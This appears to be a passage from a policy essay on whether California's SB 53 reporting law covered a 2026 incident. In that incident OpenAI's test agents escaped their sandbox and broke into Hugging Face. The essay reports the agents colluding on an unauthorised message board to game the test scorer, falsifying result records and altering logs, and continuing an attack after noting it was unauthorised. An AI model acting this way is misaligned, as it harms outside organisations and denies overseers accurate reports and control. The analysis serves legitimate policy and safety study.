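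Arguably, a law about a few companies' most powerful models is a poor tool for such problems. Many firms contribute to unemployment or the loss of privacy, and it would be very difficult to show that one developer's model materially contributed. Other laws can deal with these harms directly. The narrow definition also leaves cities and counties more freedom to act than a wider one would, because SB 53 overrides new local rules only where they specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

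That answer works better for jobs and privacy than for a lasting loss of freedom or control. Regulators can start from existing employment and privacy laws, but no comparable body of law covers a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Situation D would fall outside the definition even if California lowered the casualty threshold further, to a single death. To cover it, the state would need to add a different kind of harm to the list, as the EU did when it included fundamental rights and society as a whole.

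## The 2026 Hugging Face breach, which the reporting laws did not reach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. AI agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained "limited private data", and the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data. Nobody was injured. The breach was the first serious test of California's rules on reporting AI incidents, and Situation E is based on it.

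*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had misunderstood the scorer, and OpenAI found that the attack gained them nothing.

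Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

### The four kinds of reportable incident

SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if there is an imminent threat. The September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly lists four kinds of incident:

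- **Theft or tampering.** Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or copies them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm.** A statutory catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** Developers or users lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
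- **Deception.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out.

Only the deception category can apply before any harm occurs. Theft and loss of control require just one injury, such as a broken wrist, while the catastrophic harm category presumably requires more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. If the breach had injured a single technician, OpenAI would have had a much harder time arguing that it had nothing to report. But if a foreign government copied the weights of OpenAI's most dangerous model, the theft category would not apply until someone was hurt.

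Legislators added these injury conditions late, in September 2025 amendments that put the words "death or bodily injury" into the categories for theft and loss of control, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the change as limiting certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Without the injury condition, OpenAI would have had to report the breach if the breach counted as a loss of control.

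The narrow list may also limit protection for employees who report dangers. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, the final law protects only reports of these four kinds of incident. The Assembly committee's summary also includes disclosures that a developer's activities "pose a critical risk". On the narrower reading, an employee who saw agents escaping without hurting anyone could rely only on the deception category.

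### Deception, evaluation and increased risk

In July, before the detailed reports came out, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI tested the breach against each condition of the deception category. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, because the agents got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task, without trying to hide anything.

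The later evidence doesn't settle this. METR and Redwood found that agents had falsified the recorded results of their actions in more than 7% of the transcripts in their data, and had also tried to alter logs afterwards. But all the falsified results they saw were tests that were easy to notice, and the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans" and were mainly trying to fool the automatic scorer.

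The statute requires deception "against the frontier developer". Someone who tricks a ticket machine has arguably deceived the railway, so tricking OpenAI's test-scoring program could count as deceiving OpenAI. But the deception must also subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring", and a scoring program isn't obviously either. The altered logs fit those words better, since people use logs to check what a system has done.

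The breach happened during an evaluation, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the law as expressly excluding such tests. Arnold and Llerena disagree, arguing that the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and that OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill on set tasks. As far as they know, OpenAI did not plan for an attack on a real company.

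Their reading fits the text better because "this behavior" refers to the deception, so a test of something else shouldn't qualify for the exclusion. If any test qualified, a developer could avoid reporting whatever its models did during testing, when they often have the fewest safeguards.

Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is a material increase in catastrophic risk. The breach did little financial damage and injured nobody, so it fell far short of the harm the statute calls catastrophic. They accept that a model able to attack computers by itself could do more damage, but say the same is true of most improvements in AI.

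The word "demonstrates" leaves room for a different answer, because the breach could count if it revealed that the models were already more dangerous, even if it didn't make them so. Greaves's distinction between a catastrophe and evidence of one applies here too, and there is good reason for a reporting law to cover evidence. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It would be odd for a company to say this and also deny that the incident demonstrated any increase in risk, although it could argue that the increase was too small to be material.

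All the conditions must hold at once, so the category is narrower than any single condition would make it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lawyer gives a 70% chance that the agents' conduct was deception of the required kind, 80% that the evaluation exclusion doesn't apply, and 30% that the increase in risk was material. If these judgments are independent, the chance that OpenAI had to report is only about 17%. A company's lawyers could therefore find each condition arguable and still conclude that they probably don't need to file anything.

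Arnold and Llerena mainly object that nobody can judge these conditions without investigating first. A report should help the government find out, among other things, whether the agents were hiding something and what that implied about future danger, but the law requires the developer to answer these questions before it knows whether it has to report.

### The state's answer

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He was speaking at a joint hearing of two Assembly committees on 10 August 2026. The agenda, California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), listed OpenAI and Anthropic on one panel and the Office of Emergency Services on the next.

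Snow spoke sixteen days before OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their findings, so his office may not have known about the falsified records. His statement is an agency's interpretation of the law, not a court ruling. The new evidence strengthens the case for deception, but the law still requires a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A spokesperson for the office later defended the limit, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible for incidents such as fraudulent emails and lost laptops, which happen at any business and reveal nothing about an AI company's models. But in this case the company's own models carried out the attack, and a rule could cover such attacks without covering routine incidents.

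Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when it passed. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". When the thresholds are so high that a careful company would have nothing to report, officials can't tell from a lack of reports whether companies are obeying the law.

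### Whether OpenAI lost control

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach because there were "multiple" ways to trigger it. Because the breach fell far short of that bill's standard for critical harm, his claim has to rest on its other provisions, which had different rules for reporting incidents and required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down.

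A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have advanced state policy by about two years. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought mandatory audits and other measures could have helped prevent "these sort of loss-of-control incidents". That is plausible but hard to test, since an annual audit might have missed a problem that developed between May and July. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they didn't regret opposing the bill. Khanna still thinks the federal government should regulate AI.

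Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to calling the breach a loss of control. In comments that Common Dreams reported the day after OpenAI's disclosure, she said people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward on "a task it was directed and given access to do". She thinks few people understand the tools developers give models or the limits of the environments used to isolate them.

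Much of OpenAI's later account supports her. The company identified cheating for reward as a main cause, and found that training had reinforced similar behaviour. Some of the tasks it gave the agents may also have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

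Other findings fit her description less well. OpenAI had directed the agents to hack, but not to attack Hugging Face, and the attack continued after one agent recorded that it was "arguably unauthorized". Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group. A faulty reward may explain how they learned to behave this way, but OpenAI hadn't told them to do it.

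Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute agrees with Khlaaf that the agents were trying to do well on a test, but he draws the opposite conclusion. "The AI itself was the attacker", he said, and nobody had to misuse it for it to cause harm. The two disagree mainly about whether an AI system that pursues an assigned goal by forbidden means is still under control.

Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. It arguably did under the wording of the EU's code of practice, where the test is whether people can reliably direct a model. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, and the company didn't begin stopping the test runs until 19 July. The breach probably doesn't meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because regaining control seems to have been neither impossible nor extremely costly once OpenAI noticed the problem. The dispute has little effect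 under SB 53 for now, since a loss of control is reportable only if it injures someone, but it would matter a great deal if California removed that condition.

### Warnings that come before the harm

A rule that requires reports only after harm doesn't cover near misses, however alarming. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI says an internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. If escapes without injury had been reportable, and the 15-day deadline had run from that discovery, a report would have been due by mid-June, almost a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

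A report might not have prevented the attack. The OpenAI leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the message board, so the company might not have realised in May that it had anything to report. The Office of Emergency Services might also have received the report and done nothing. But writing even a short report would have forced someone at OpenAI to ask how an isolated agent had reached the internet.

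A run of harmless escapes is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI has told California's Attorney General that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 escapes had a one in a thousand chance of causing a mass-casualty disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 8%, so 92% of the time there would be nothing to report under a rule based on disasters. By the rule for tests without failures, 80 escapes with no disaster are compatible with a risk of almost 4% per escape. The real incidents surely varied in severity, so these figures only illustrate how little the lack of a disaster shows.

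Lowering the reporting threshold would bring in trivial cases. AI models often cheat on difficult tests, as METR reported before the breach, so a duty to report all unauthorised behaviour would produce a great many reports about models looking up answers. A duty to report every escape from a test environment would be easier to manage. If each report took ten hours, 80 of them would take one person about five months. That would be a small burden for OpenAI, but it might not be for the state office that had to read reports from every developer.

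One possible rule would require a report whenever a model enters an outside organisation's computers without permission. It would cover the Hugging Face breach but not stolen laptops or most cheating. It would also exclude agents that took over the developer's own systems, as OpenAI's agents did with one of its research clusters in July. It might include an agent that only ignored a website's ban on automated visitors.

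Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much the government or the public is likely to learn from an incident. They suggest reporting events that are unexpected, indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or show a failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. This is a better test of what officials need to know, though a company could still argue that it had expected an embarrassing incident. An agency would have to write more exact rules and revise them as some kinds of incident became familiar, and Arnold and Llerena want legislators to give agencies that power.

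They also want officials to be able to demand more detail than the current laws require. Industry groups complained in 2025 that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. The breach supports their complaint, because OpenAI took 37 days after tracing the attack to publish its full report. Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice first and a full account later.

The public knows a lot about this breach only because OpenAI chose to cooperate. OpenAI also set the limits of the outside inquiry, which did not examine whether the company's safeguards were adequate or how well it had investigated the incident. When reporting is voluntary, a company that discloses its failures attracts more criticism than one that keeps quiet.

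### Proposals since July

Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported on 22 August that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, noted that the company had opposed the law. OpenAI has already disclosed its worst incident, so it has something to gain from a rule that makes its competitors disclose theirs, but that doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

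In early September, Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, asked AI companies to agree on a pace of development that outsiders could verify (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). Their proposal is voluntary and doesn't change what counts as a critical safety incident. The three legislators said it was no substitute for government action, which they expected to move more slowly than the technology.

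Illinois's law uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as California's, but it is also the first in the country to require outside safety audits. An auditor could notice repeated escapes even if none had injured anyone, so audits may partly make up for the narrow definition.

Governor Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". But the law's required yearly review concerns which models and developers it covers, so changing the injury conditions would probably take a new bill. The Assembly scheduled a hearing on how the law was working, *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*, for 27 October. The definition does not appear to have changed by mid-November.

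In September there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, so no general federal definition covered what the reporting laws missed. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill in Congress that would instead temporarily suspend state AI laws.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither claim requires the state to show that more than 50 people were hurt.

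The unfair-competition claim concerns unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also says the company broke its internal policies.

A public nuisance is something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains the state's argument that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This argument lets the state rely on possible future harm as well as the limited damage at Hugging Face. Bonta argues that a future loss of control could threaten almost anything that depends on a computer or the internet.

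Bonta, like Khlaaf, rejects "rogue" AI as science fiction, but he still describes the incidents as losses of control. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. An attack nobody could have predicted would be harder to blame on the company. The complaint also cites more than 80 losses of control, but OpenAI reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders.

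The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the penalties would come to $400,000. That is less than the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53, though a court could count many more violations. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalties.

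OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It said it takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the Attorney General's office. In a fuller statement to the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), the company pointed to its published reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions.

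OpenAI is right that the problem is wider than one company, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their systems entered other organisations' computers without permission. That may be a reason to regulate the whole industry, but it is a weak defence against the claim that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate. The disclosures could help the state's case, because a danger that several major laboratories have identified is easier to foresee. As of mid-November, no court had decided whether OpenAI broke the law.
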